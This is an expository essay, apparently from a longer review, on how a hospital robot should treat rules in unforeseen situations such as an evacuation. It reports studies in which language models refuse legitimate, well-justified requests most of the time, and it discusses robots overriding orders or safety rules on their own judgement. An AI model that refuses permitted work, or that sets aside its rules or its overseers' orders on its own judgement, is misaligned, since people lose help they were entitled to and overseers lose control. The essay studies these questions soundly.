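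Later work built on the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats all of them as evidence about one underlying goal. In its experiments, this reduced the burden on designers and improved the robot's performance. A hospital could likewise write one rule for a busy ward, one for a quiet corridor at night and one for a fire drill, and the robot would look for a purpose that explained all three. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the rewards a designer can choose from need not match the ones she might truly want. This distinction suits written rules, which are usually much simpler than the reasons for them.

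### Language models on letter and purpose

Inverse reward design works with numerical reward functions, but hospitals write their rules in words. Language models can process written rules directly. Their training text also includes a great deal of human argument about rules, so they may already be able to infer, to some extent, what a rule is for.

Nunes and colleagues gave the stories about shoes, dogs, vehicles and hunting to models as well as people, testing 13 models across five experiments. The models might have seen the published stories in training, so the first experiment, which tested four models, also used new stories that went online only after those models' training had ended. All four still took account of both letter and purpose. In the new stories, breaking the letter of a rule raised a model's agreement that someone had broken the rule by about 2.6 to 3.5 points on the seven-point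 scale, and defeating the rule's purpose raised it by about 2.4 to 3.2 points.

The second experiment used newer and smaller models, varied their instructions and sometimes reversed the answer scale. The correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was typically about 0.9 and never below 0.77. This counts against Arnold and Scheutz's doubt that models trained with human feedback would capture the spirit of a norm.

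But the stories include each rule's purpose, so the models showed only that they could apply a purpose, which is easier than inferring one. The corridor robot's stop rule comes with no explanation. A model could probably guess the reason for such an ordinary rule, but this experiment did not test that, and guessing would be harder for a rule with an unusual history.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the typical spread of human answers to a story was 1.16 points, compared with just under 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. A robot that consulted such a model would get a good estimate of the average opinion but a poor one of how many staff disagreed with it.

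Nunes and colleagues also told models either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for fifteen, although the instruction did not change how long they took. The verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 stayed the same. The six other models changed some of their verdicts, in directions that differed from model to model, and the newer models' changes were less consistent when the researchers reworded the surrounding instructions. If a robot's software describes an evacuation to its model in urgent language, that language could alter how the model interprets the rule. The researchers also let five models reason for longer, which made no detectable difference in three of them.

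### Recognising a good exception and refusing anyway

A model that judges a rule sensibly may still act as if every rule should be obeyed. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to help write 1,290 short requests in which a user asks how to get around a rule. In the control cases, the rule is fair and the user has no good excuse. In the others, the authority is illegitimate, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone is applying the rule unfairly, or the user has a good reason to be an exception.

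That last group includes actions that break the letter of a rule but respect its purpose. One kind is labelled "Rule didn't consider this scenario", and its example closely resembles the hospital corridor case. A building's emergency exits have alarms and signs restricting them to emergencies. During a fire drill, something blocks the accessible route, so a member of staff takes a wheelchair user out through an emergency exit.

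The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the answers. Two people checked 200 of these classifications and nearly always agreed with them about whether an answer helped.

| Requests | Share of answers that gave usable help |
|---|---|
| Control cases | 4.2% |
| All cases with a good reason to break the rule | 24.6% |
| Cases in which the user has a good reason to be an exception | 22.7% |

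The 22.7% covers thirteen kinds of exception, from conscientious objection to crossing an empty street at two in the morning, so it does not measure unforeseen cases separately. The models helped slightly more often when the rule was bad, but they still declined three times out of four. They declined 59.6% of the time even when helping required no dangerous knowledge, so such knowledge does not explain most of the refusals.

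In 57.5% of the answers to cases with a good reason to break the rule, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but many of those answers still ended in refusal. The human checkers thought GPT-5.4 was too quick to credit answers with such discussion, so the true figure is probably lower. Even so, a fair number of models seem to have identified a problem with a rule and refused anyway.

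Pattison and colleagues found no model that reliably helped in the cases with a good reason and refused in the control cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped in no more than 11% of the cases with a good reason. Grok-4 helped in 58% of them, but also in a third of the control cases, so its greater willingness to help does not necessarily mean better judgement.

The refusals have some justification. The requests were written so that a careful reader could see the facts supported the user, but a model in ordinary use has only the user's word that the accessible route is blocked. A robot in the building could check. But it would also be breaking the rule itself, whereas the chatbot was only asked for advice, so the robot's designers might reasonably want it to be more reluctant.

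### One rule among fifty-seven

A working robot would have many rules, and models interpret a rule differently when it is presented with others. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges of whether a chatbot's answer had broken any of 57 rules. Across 500 conversations, they compared each model's verdict on a rule presented alone with its verdict when the rule appeared in the full list.

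In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke the rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules. Depending on the model, judgments changed statistically significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules when all of them were given together, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency.

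The rules were a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Liao and colleagues describe it and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude as the only official documents of this type that are public and up to date. The Model Spec has clearer rule headings and an explicit order of priority. Its highest-level rules require models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and try to prevent imminent real-world harm. All three rules would matter to a robot in an evacuation, and the judges were more lenient about each of them when it appeared in the full list.

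Leniency may not be a mistake, since courts also read each provision in light of the others and nobody has established the correct verdict for these conversations. But Liao and colleagues worry that the change happens inside the model's reasoning, so a rule that its writers meant to be absolute can become negotiable without anyone deciding that it should. If a hospital tested its robot's stop rule alone and then added fifty other rules, it would not know how strictly the robot now applied the stop rule.

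They also report that conflicts between the overall verdict and the separate ones become more common as the list grows, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that growth may come simply from making more checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, at random, 57 separate checks would produce at least one false report in about 44% of conversations. The comparison of individual rules does not have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

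Requiring the judge to give a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict helped three models and made two worse. Further training reduced one model's conflict rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the list of rules also helped. Both rewritten lists that the researchers examined had gained rules about which rules take priority and when some do not apply. The explicit priorities that logicians write for their programs seem to help language models too.

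### Constitutions for robots

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model write rules for robots from examples of things going wrong. They call a set of these rules a "constitution", which is written in plain language and given to the robot's model before each decision. They also used the examples to build a set of test questions called ASIMOV.

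The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model that handles both pictures and text proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator adds it. The first model then describes several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and writes rules that would forbid the bad ones. Context can change whether an instruction is acceptable. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit a demolition robot but is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

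Other questions come from hospital injury reports. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and students are about to change classes. The question is whether it is acceptable to leave without putting up warning signs. ASIMOV has about 2.9 million instructions, most of them for training. The test set has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 of them.

This way of writing rules avoids Arnold and Scheutz's objection about behaviour, because each rule starts from a harm it should prevent. A robot that stored the original example with the rule would have a record of the rule's purpose.

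Sermanet and colleagues also revised their constitutions automatically, partly by imagining changes to a situation, which can reveal where a rule is too strict or too lax. In one question, someone is mowing a steep, slippery slope on a riding mower. Their software made the question harder by adding that the mower has roll-over protection and excellent traction, but also a known fault, so a simple rule about slopes is no longer enough to answer it. Revision raised one constitution's agreement with people's judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. It also tended to make the rules more general, which is encouraging because long lists of narrow exceptions are hard to complete.

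With the best constitution, the model's answers matched people's 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with any human-written constitution or with none. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate the questions and rules, and the same method might well do better with the several newer generations of the model that Google has since released.

A more basic limitation is that a model generated the list of dangers. It can list far more than a hospital committee could in an afternoon, including some that the committee would have missed. But both can miss a situation, and the test questions will not reveal the gap, because they come from the same process as the rules.

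The right length for a constitution is also uncertain. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a very short one relies on the underlying model being well-intentioned, and they found that a long, detailed one held up better when someone had tampered with the model. But Liao and colleagues' results suggest that each rule in a long list may have less effect.

### From a written case to a real corridor

A written case supplies much of the information that a robot would have to work out for itself. Readers of the restaurant story know that the man is blind and that his guide dog is well trained, but a robot at the door would have to establish both facts before it could consider what the rule against dogs is for. The writer of a case also leaves out nearly everything irrelevant, so readers can assume that the remaining details matter.

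Some questions that come with a picture can be answered from the text alone. The text of one ASIMOV question describes a recycling robot that is told to ignore a curious child watching it and crush the rubbish, so the problem is clear without the picture. Sermanet and colleagues recognised this limitation and collected 59 further scenes by hand, with questions such as whether to "place finger under this". The answer depends on what "this" is, which only the picture shows.

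*EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark for understanding physical social norms, comes closer to a robot's situation by using first-person video. A video can show that a nurse is speeding up, or that she has both hands on a bed and cannot easily stop. But someone has already selected the clip. A robot has to find the few seconds that matter in a day of uneventful footage while people are moving around it.

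Neither good judgement about a rule's purpose nor good logic can make up for wrong facts. A language model given the Cruise software's mistaken description of the collision might have correctly inferred why the car should not drag anyone and still have approved pulling over.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives the right answer in 95% of written evacuation cases, but the robot recognises only 60% of real evacuations and obeys its stop rule in the rest. The robot would then do the right thing in about 57% of real evacuations. If it also mistook one ordinary crowd in 200 for an evacuation and met 50 crowds a day, it would make that mistake about every four days. Each time, it might set aside its stop rule among visitors who had no reason to expect it to move.

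## Choosing whether to comply, ask or depart

In an unforeseen circumstance, a robot can comply with its rule, ask a person what to do, or depart from the rule on its own judgement. The best choice depends on how likely the rule is to be wrong for the case, how much harm each mistake would do and how long an answer would take. A robot that does not notice anything unusual complies by default.

### Noticing that something is unusual

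One way to detect trouble is to measure how unsure the robot is about its next move. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to such a model's parameters and compare the actions the altered copies produce. If the actions differ, the robot is probably in a situation its training didn't cover. On a simulated benchmark with altered conditions, this method gave the best warning of failure, on average, of those they compared, and it was competitive on a real robot with an unfamiliar object.

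*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that a robot's uncertainty can be low for most of a failed run, with short spikes just before the run goes wrong. If uncertainty is 0.1 for 97 steps and 0.9 for three, the average is 0.124, so a monitor based on the average would probably miss the problem. In simulation, using the highest value in a short moving window predicted failures substantially better.

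A robot can also compare its present situation with familiar ones. *SentryVLA* (Beksi, 2026) scores each moment by the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal state, which measures how far that state lies from the average relative to how much it normally varies. Head counts and walking speeds can illustrate the idea. Suppose the corridor robot detects an average of 8 people (standard deviation 5) walking at 1.2 metres per second (standard deviation 0.2). Eighteen people is only two standard deviations above average, as might happen in a busy hour. A speed of 2 metres per second is much more unusual, at four standard deviations above average.

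Another sign of unforeseen circumstances is that an expected event does not happen. If the corridor usually clears within 30 seconds, a two-minute wait is evidence that something has changed, just as a driver eventually starts to doubt a light that stays red. The delay does not identify the cause, but designers can use it without having to specify causes such as fires or gas leaks in advance.

Designers can also specify the conditions under which a robot may work alone. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding or any other deviation from the standard procedure. A hospital could specify that its delivery robot works alone only when no alarm is sounding. Such limits are easy to check, but someone has to think of them, and the robot needs a sensor for each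 one.

### Why an evacuation can look ordinary

Monitors of model uncertainty mostly estimate whether a robot is about to fail at its task. The corridor robot's rule requires it to stand still, which it can do perfectly. Altered copies of its model would probably all output that same action, so the monitor would report no problem while the exit stayed blocked.

The people around the robot may also look normal. Staff usually tell people to walk in an evacuation, so a well-run one can look like the end of visiting hours, with many people heading the same way at an ordinary speed. A camera can't record that they are leaving for a different reason.

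A rule can also work well in an unfamiliar situation. A brass band visiting the children's ward would be very unfamiliar to the robot, but the stop rule would still work well. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes would raise a false alarm about the band and might miss the evacuation.

Monitoring the rule's assumption directly is probably better. If the designers record that the stop rule assumes the way will clear within a minute, the robot can check this with a clock. The designers would still miss any assumption they had not realised they were making.

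### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. If more than one step is plausible, the robot asks.

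Language models can give wrong answers high confidence, so designers need a sound way to decide how much confidence makes a step plausible. KnowNo sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice cases with known answers. As a simplified, invented example, suppose designers have 99 practice cases and want the plausible steps to include the right one at least 90% of the time. If the model gave the right step a confidence of at least 0.3 in 90 of the cases, they set the threshold at 0.3. The robot then asks if the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, because both are plausible. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, it uses the plastic bowl.

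Ren and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food for a simulated person and had only partial information about that person's preferences. The robot's plans were right in 76% of trials with help and 41% without. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler way of setting the threshold needed help at 72% of steps to do equally well.

Asking clearly helped, but the robots had to ask often. At that rate, ten hospital robots that each faced ten such decisions an hour would send about 58 requests an hour. Robots with current language models would probably ask less often, since the language model in these trials dates from 2023. When Ren and colleagues switched to a model that handled the multiple-choice format badly, the planner needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, up from 67%, to achieve the same rate of correct plans.

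KnowNo has a statistical guarantee of success, but it depends on conditions that are unlikely to hold in an evacuation. New situations must come from the same distribution as the practice cases, and an unforeseen circumstance probably does not. The robot must also describe its surroundings correctly to the language model and be able to carry out the step it chooses, and the person must answer faithfully.

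Later researchers have extended KnowNo in several directions. *INSIGHT* (2025) addresses vision-language-action models, for which uncertainty is harder to measure because they produce long sequences of motor commands instead of a few options in words. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) cites several new tests of whether robots hold back when they should, including one called "The yes-man syndrome".

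A test that counted only correct actions would favour a robot that asked about everything. *PACT* (2026) therefore proposes a measure called clarification utility:

Clarification utility = share of correct actions ÷ (1 + questions per step)

A robot that acts correctly at 90% of steps and asks a question at every second step scores 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. One that acts correctly at 65% of steps and never asks scores higher, at 0.65, despite making three and a half times as many mistakes. This measure may be reasonable for a robot that fetches kitchen utensils, but it is a poor guide for one that could injure someone, because it treats all mistakes as equally serious.

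### How much an answer is worth

The corridor robot's designers could instead assign a penalty to each kind of mistake. Suppose the robot has stopped in the exit and cannot tell whether people are evacuating. To use invented numbers, complying by staying when it should move has a penalty of 20. Departing from the rule by moving when it should stay has a penalty of 80, because the robot is heavy and could knock someone over. The right action has no penalty. Unlike the weights that designers give to norms, these penalties measure the harm of misjudging whether the rule fits.

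If *p* is the chance that complying is wrong, the expected loss is 20 × *p* from complying and 80 × (1 − *p*) from departing. Asking gives the robot the right answer but causes a delay, so it is the best choice when the loss from the delay is smaller than both expected losses.

| Chance that complying is wrong | Average cost of complying | Average cost of departing | Asking is best if it costs less than |
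|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 76 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 4 | 4 |

An answer is most valuable when the probability that the rule is wrong for the case is 0.8, where complying and departing have the same average loss. Departing is better than complying only above that probability. A robot that is 70% sure its rule is wrong for the case still does better by following it, with an average loss of 14 instead of 24. These losses give the stop rule something like Schauer's presumptive force.

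The value of an answer also determines how long the robot should wait for one. If each minute of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5 and *p* is 0.5, asking is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than 20 minutes. That limit would hardly matter on an ordinary day, because an operator who takes two minutes per request can answer 30 an hour, enough for a few robots with occasional questions.

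Suppose an evacuation brings one request a minute and the operator answers one every two minutes. After 20 minutes, ten requests are waiting. A robot that asks at that point has to wait 20 minutes for an answer and gains nothing by asking. Waymo's cars created a similar backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

### When the operator is slow or wrong

This calculation assumes that the robot knows the harms involved, the probability and the length of the queue. It also assumes that delay is equally harmful whether or not the rule fits, and that the operator always answers correctly. The last two assumptions are especially doubtful in an evacuation.

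The robot stands in the exit while it waits for an answer. A penalty of half a point a minute may be fair if people can squeeze past, but in a fire the right penalty might be 5 points a minute. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the answer came within two minutes, and with 60 requests an hour, the wait would reach that length two minutes after the rush began.

Suppose also that the operator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever action is right. At *p* = 0.5, a wrong answer is equally likely to cause a loss of 20 or 80, an average of 50, so her mistakes add 5 to the expected loss from asking. If the loss from delay is unchanged, the longest worthwhile wait falls from 20 minutes to 10. If she is wrong 20% of the time, her mistakes add 10, and asking has no benefit even if she replies instantly.

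Remote operators could easily make such mistakes, since they may know little about the corridor beyond what the robot's cameras show. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) observes that earlier studies of help requests did not examine how people with different knowledge of the scene, or of the robot's controls, respond to the same request. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot takes the operator's expertise into account when deciding whether to ask. It explores an area, and a remote operator can suggest where it should go. The software predicts how well the robot would do with and without help, so that it asks only when help is likely to be worthwhile.

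Robots in the same building could shorten the queue by sharing answers. If eight of them ask about the same crowd, the operator can tell all eight at once that people are evacuating. However, a wrong answer would also reach all eight.

If the queue for an answer is too long, the robot must rely on its own estimate. At *p* = 0.5 it should comply, but it can keep collecting evidence. Suppose its bumpers register people pushing against it, which is eight times as likely when it should move as when it should stay. The odds that complying is wrong rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%. The expected loss is now about 18 for complying and about 9 for departing, so the robot should move without waiting for an answer.

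### Conditions for refusing an order

Robots also receive direct orders from people, and sometimes they should refuse them. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for accepting an order:

1. The robot knows how to do what the person wants.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its social role obliges it to do this for the person.
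5. Doing it would not violate any norm.

Their software adopts a goal if the robot is obliged to pursue it and is not permitted to refuse. The robot is permitted to refuse anything that might harm a person or the robot itself. In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot's sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

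The person's promise to catch the robot worked as an exception to the rule about edges. The robot relied on the person's word, and Briggs and Scheutz do not describe any check that someone was in position to catch it. They present the demonstration as a proof of concept, with hand-written explanations for the refusals.

Scheutz gives harder cases in Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (2016). A child might pretend to play catch in front of an open window and then duck so that the robot throws the ball outside. To refuse, the robot would have to consider where the ball might land and what the child intended. At the time, Scheutz said his laboratory's programs were still a long way from handling such cases.

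These conditions suit an order to do something risky better than they suit the stop rule. The robot at the edge of the table could safely refuse by staying where it was. In the corridor, staying where it is may harm people. Permission to refuse anything that might cause harm does not help the robot choose between staying and moving, because either could cause harm.

People may also overrule a robot's refusal. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had 27 participants order a robot to knock down towers of cans. The robot protested when they chose a tower that another robot had just built, but 20 of them eventually made it knock the tower down. The robot pleaded with them but did not name a norm. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues recommend that robots consistently name a norm when they refuse.

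### When inferring wishes beats obeying orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked when a robot serves someone better by acting on her inferred preferences than by following her orders. In their model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses each order to update its estimate of her preferences, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. They compare it with a robot that always obeys by calculating the "autonomy advantage":

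Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

R is how much the person values an action, and E means the average over possible cases.

They proved that an ideal robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, if its model of her is correct. It does better than the obedient robot if she sometimes gives the wrong order. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

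Suppose a ward manager has sent the delivery robot along a quiet back route fifty times during visiting hours, and one afternoon she sends it down the crowded main corridor because a patient on the back route has an infection. If the robot's model does not include infections, the robot could reasonably infer that her order was a mistake and take the back route. It would then override a sensible order because it lacked the concept to understand her reason.

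In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and they could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with an accurate model, but they still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

Anything the designers did not foresee is quite likely to be missing from the robot's model too. If the corridor robot has no concept of an exit, a nurse's order to get out of the doorway will look like a mistake, but the robot should still obey her. It has less reason to obey the stop rule. In the model, the person sees the current situation when giving each order, as the nurse does, whereas the people who wrote the stop rule never saw the evacuation.

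Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a relevant feature. The robot obeys an initial set of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that had been the first order it received. A robot with the right features would nearly always have done so. If the robot often would not have, it probably lacks a relevant feature and should go on obeying. In simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that until then designers should ensure that robots err on the side of obedience.

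The robot in the 2017 model could obey or act on its own estimate, but could not ask. KnowNo and its extensions added that option. Other researchers have reduced how much a robot needs to infer by having it judge whether an order would cause harm, as a guide dog does.

### Intelligent disobedience

Intelligent disobedience means deliberately overriding an instruction to prevent harm. A trained guide dog refuses to move if its handler tells it to go forward when a car is coming. It may also pull the handler away from an obstacle. The dog can do this without knowing where the handler wants to go, because it only has to recognise the danger.

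Mirsky argues that robots should be able to do the same and describes a five-step model developed with the computer scientist Peter Stone. The robot has a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe. It interprets the current instruction, infers the handler's plan and checks the plan against the standing goal. If they conflict, it can suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or override the instruction. Inferring the plan lets the robot object early. For example, a guide robot may recognise that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and suggest another route before they get there.

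Mirsky also grades disobedience by how much autonomy a robot has, on a scale from 0 to 5. A guide dog that refuses to cross the road is at level 2. One that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes control. At level 4, a robot breaks a constraint on its own operation, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire.

The corridor robot would also be at level 4 if it broke its stop rule by moving, so it would need a more advanced ability than the guide dog needs to refuse. Mirsky wrote in 2025 that the deliberation required at this level was not yet technologically possible. That judgement may soon be out of date, since language models can already discuss whether a rule should be obeyed, though a robot would still need to get the facts right.

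For now, Mirsky wants researchers to study robots that fully share their team's objectives, within clear boundaries and with human designers in ultimate control. One suggested boundary is that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions. This would be hard to follow in a packed corridor, and the same paper says that strict collision avoidance can make robots overly cautious and that some contact is acceptable.

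In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the guide-dog case as a game. A leader proposes actions, and a follower obeys or blocks each one. The leader recognises actions that reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The follower earns a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless action.

Hornig and Mirsky show that the best strategies lead the players to the goal if a safe route exists. The follower does not need a reward for reaching the goal, so designers could build a robot that attends only to safety. If there is no safe route, the players can get stuck in a "safety trap", where the follower prevents harm indefinitely but the leader never reaches the goal. The follower can score well in a trap because it earns a point each time it blocks a harmful proposal.

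The robot in the exit is in a similar position, since it avoids hitting anyone by never moving. But in the game, blocking an action leaves the environment unchanged, so waiting does no harm. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that their model assumes an unchanging environment and that a real follower could mistake a harmful action for a safe one. Conditions in an evacuation change by the minute, and the robot may not know which actions are harmful.

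### Sharing the decision with people nearby

In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) propose that people and robots share the reasoning about what a norm requires. They draw on the philosophical idea of the "extended mind", that thinking can take place partly outside the head, for example in a notebook. They argue that a robot's software likewise need not contain a complete norm. Cues in the surroundings can supply part of it, and people and robots can work out the rest by exchanging information and revising their plans together.

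In the corridor, a nurse knows that people are evacuating, and the robot has a map that shows an alcove just behind it. If she tells it to clear the exit, she gives it the information it lacked, and it can find its way to the alcove. Asking her is probably quicker and more reliable than asking a remote operator, because she can see the situation and answer within seconds.

The hospital would need to decide whose orders count. Briggs and Scheutz's software already distinguishes ordinary supervisors from administrators, who can give orders that nobody else can. The hospital could let anyone send the robot to the nearest wall but allow only staff to send it further. Visitors could then clear an exit but not take the medicines away.

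Shared reasoning is much harder when nobody can answer the robot. Everyone nearby may be busy moving beds, or the only person there may be an unconscious patient. People who are available may still respond too slowly, as Cruise's remote staff did after the collision.

People have to plan for such cases in advance. The hospital can decide what the robot should do if nobody answers within ten seconds. It can also connect the robot to the fire alarm and paint bays along the corridor where a stopped robot would not block anyone. A robot that heads for the nearest bay when the alarm sounds doesn't have to work out what an evacuation requires, because the hospital has already done so. Even this plan could fail, for instance if the bay were full of abandoned wheelchairs.

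Designers can also reduce the harm from a wrong departure. Suppose the robot has soft bumpers and can only creep towards the wall, so that a wrong departure does 15 units of harm instead of 80. At *p* = 0.5, the average harm is 7.5 from departing now and still 10 from complying. The robot should move once the chance that complying is wrong exceeds 15 ÷ 35, or about 43%, instead of 80%. It could then leave the exit on much weaker evidence, without waiting for anyone to answer.

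## Keeping the team informed and the robot accountable

A robot that leaves the exit on its own judgement can be right about the evacuation and still collide with a porter who expected it to stay there. Warning the porter first removes much of that risk. Afterwards, the hospital has to decide whether the robot was right, who is responsible if it wasn't, and whether to change the rule.

### What colleagues lose when the robot departs

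Klein and colleagues explain that when teammates share expectations about how anyone who sees a problem would respond, they can infer from the lack of that response that the problem is absent. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has always stopped for people. A porter pushing a bed towards a corner sees the robot moving ahead of her, infers that nobody is beside it, and keeps up her speed. If the robot is edging past a patient because it has detected an evacuation, her inference is wrong and she may push the bed into him.

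The harm can outlast the evacuation. Once the porter has seen the robot move with someone next to it, she can no longer treat its movement as a sign that the way is clear, even on a quiet afternoon. She could keep relying on the stop rule if she knew why the robot had broken it and that it would not do so on ordinary days.

The Basic Compact, the agreement that holds a team's joint work together, covers this situation. Klein and colleagues say that members must keep renewing it, and that anyone who means to drop out of the joint activity must tell the others. In their example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he drives behind Alice, who slows down and avoids complicated short cuts for his sake. If they have agreed this directly, each must signal before going off alone. If a third person arranged it, neither is sure what the other has accepted, and when Bob takes a wrong turn,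 Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and leave him.

A hospital's robot and porters are usually in the second position, because a manager made the arrangement. The porters know what the manager told them about the robot, but the robot's software probably contains nothing about what they were told.

Klein and colleagues add that some teams simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complicated interactions. "Always stop at one metre" is such a simplification, and a sensible one for a robot that can't tell anyone its plan has changed.

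### The joint action ladder

A warning helps only if the recipient notices and understands it. Researchers who study joint activity describe a "joint action ladder", in which the person receiving a signal notices it, reads it, and states how they interpret it and what they will do next. Klein and colleagues say each team member's responsibilities include acknowledging signals, sending back an interpretation and showing readiness to act. In the corridor, signals have to travel in both directions.

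| Step | A nurse tells the robot to clear the exit | The robot warns people that it will move |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A light on the robot turns towards her | People look round at a tone |
| Read | The software picks out her words over the alarm | People make out "moving to the wall" |
| State an interpretation | The robot announces, "You want me out of the doorway" | The nurse calls out, "It's going to the wall" |
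| State the next action | The robot announces, "Moving left, slowly" | She pulls a patient back and waves the robot on |

If a robot only beeps, people get to the first step but still have to guess whether it is stuck, is about to move or is warning them that they are standing too close. Practice makes shorter signals possible. Klein and colleagues point out that in a relay race, the runner with the baton need only call "stick" and the next runner reaches back for it. A visitor would need words from the robot, but porters who have rehearsed with it might need only an arrow of light on the floor.

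Before it moves, the corridor robot should announce that it is about to do something unusual and say where it will go and when it will start. It can explain why later. It should then pause for a few seconds so that somebody can object, move slowly in the direction it gave, and tell people once it has gone back to its normal rule. Without that last message, people would not know how long to keep watching it.

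A crowd won't answer in words, so the robot has to rely on what people do. If they step back, they have probably understood. If they don't react, they may have accepted the plan or may not have heard it, and the robot should assume they didn't hear it.

The evacuation example used invented penalties of 20 for wrongly staying and 80 for wrongly moving, so the robot should move only if it is more than 80% sure that its rule is wrong for the case. If a clear warning halves the harm from a wrong move, to 40, the threshold falls to 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%. If the alarm drowns out the robot's speaker and smoke hides its light, the threshold returns to 80%, and the robot needs stronger evidence to act on its own. It could also unlock its wheels and let people push it.

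The one clear exception to warning first is when the robot is pressing a visitor against the wall. It should then ease off immediately and explain afterwards.

### Blame for acting and for standing still

The people around a robot will judge its actions, and may judge them differently from a nurse's. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, in which some participants read about a human who could sacrifice one person to save several, and others read about a robot facing the same choice. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

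Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, found the same asymmetry in three further studies where doing nothing let four people die. Participants blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, while the reverse was true for humans. They may excuse a person who is reluctant to kill but see no such reluctance in a machine.

The robot's appearance matters too. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* summarises an online study in which participants saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a human alongside the story. They blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving the runaway train on its course, but judged the humanoid robot as they judged the human. A hospital delivery robot is generally a box on wheels, so people would probably judge it as they judged the mechanical one.

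All the early studies used American participants. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants in two experiments and found parallel patterns of blame, so the asymmetry is not unique to the United States.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue in which the robot had to act. Participants judged a robot that saved one innocent accident victim more favourably than one that saved two people who were to blame for the accident. This suggests that people want robots to consider more than the number of lives saved. The preference for action in the earlier studies may therefore be partly a dislike of robots that do nothing.

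This suggests that a hospital may be criticized even if its robot stays still in the corridor as instructed. But the evidence is indirect, because these dilemmas involve deliberately sacrificing or abandoning people, with the consequences known in advance, and don't involve a robot that breaks a working rule. The participants had also never planned their own movements around the robot, so they had no reason to resent a surprise, whereas a porter whose bed the robot had just hit might blame it for moving.

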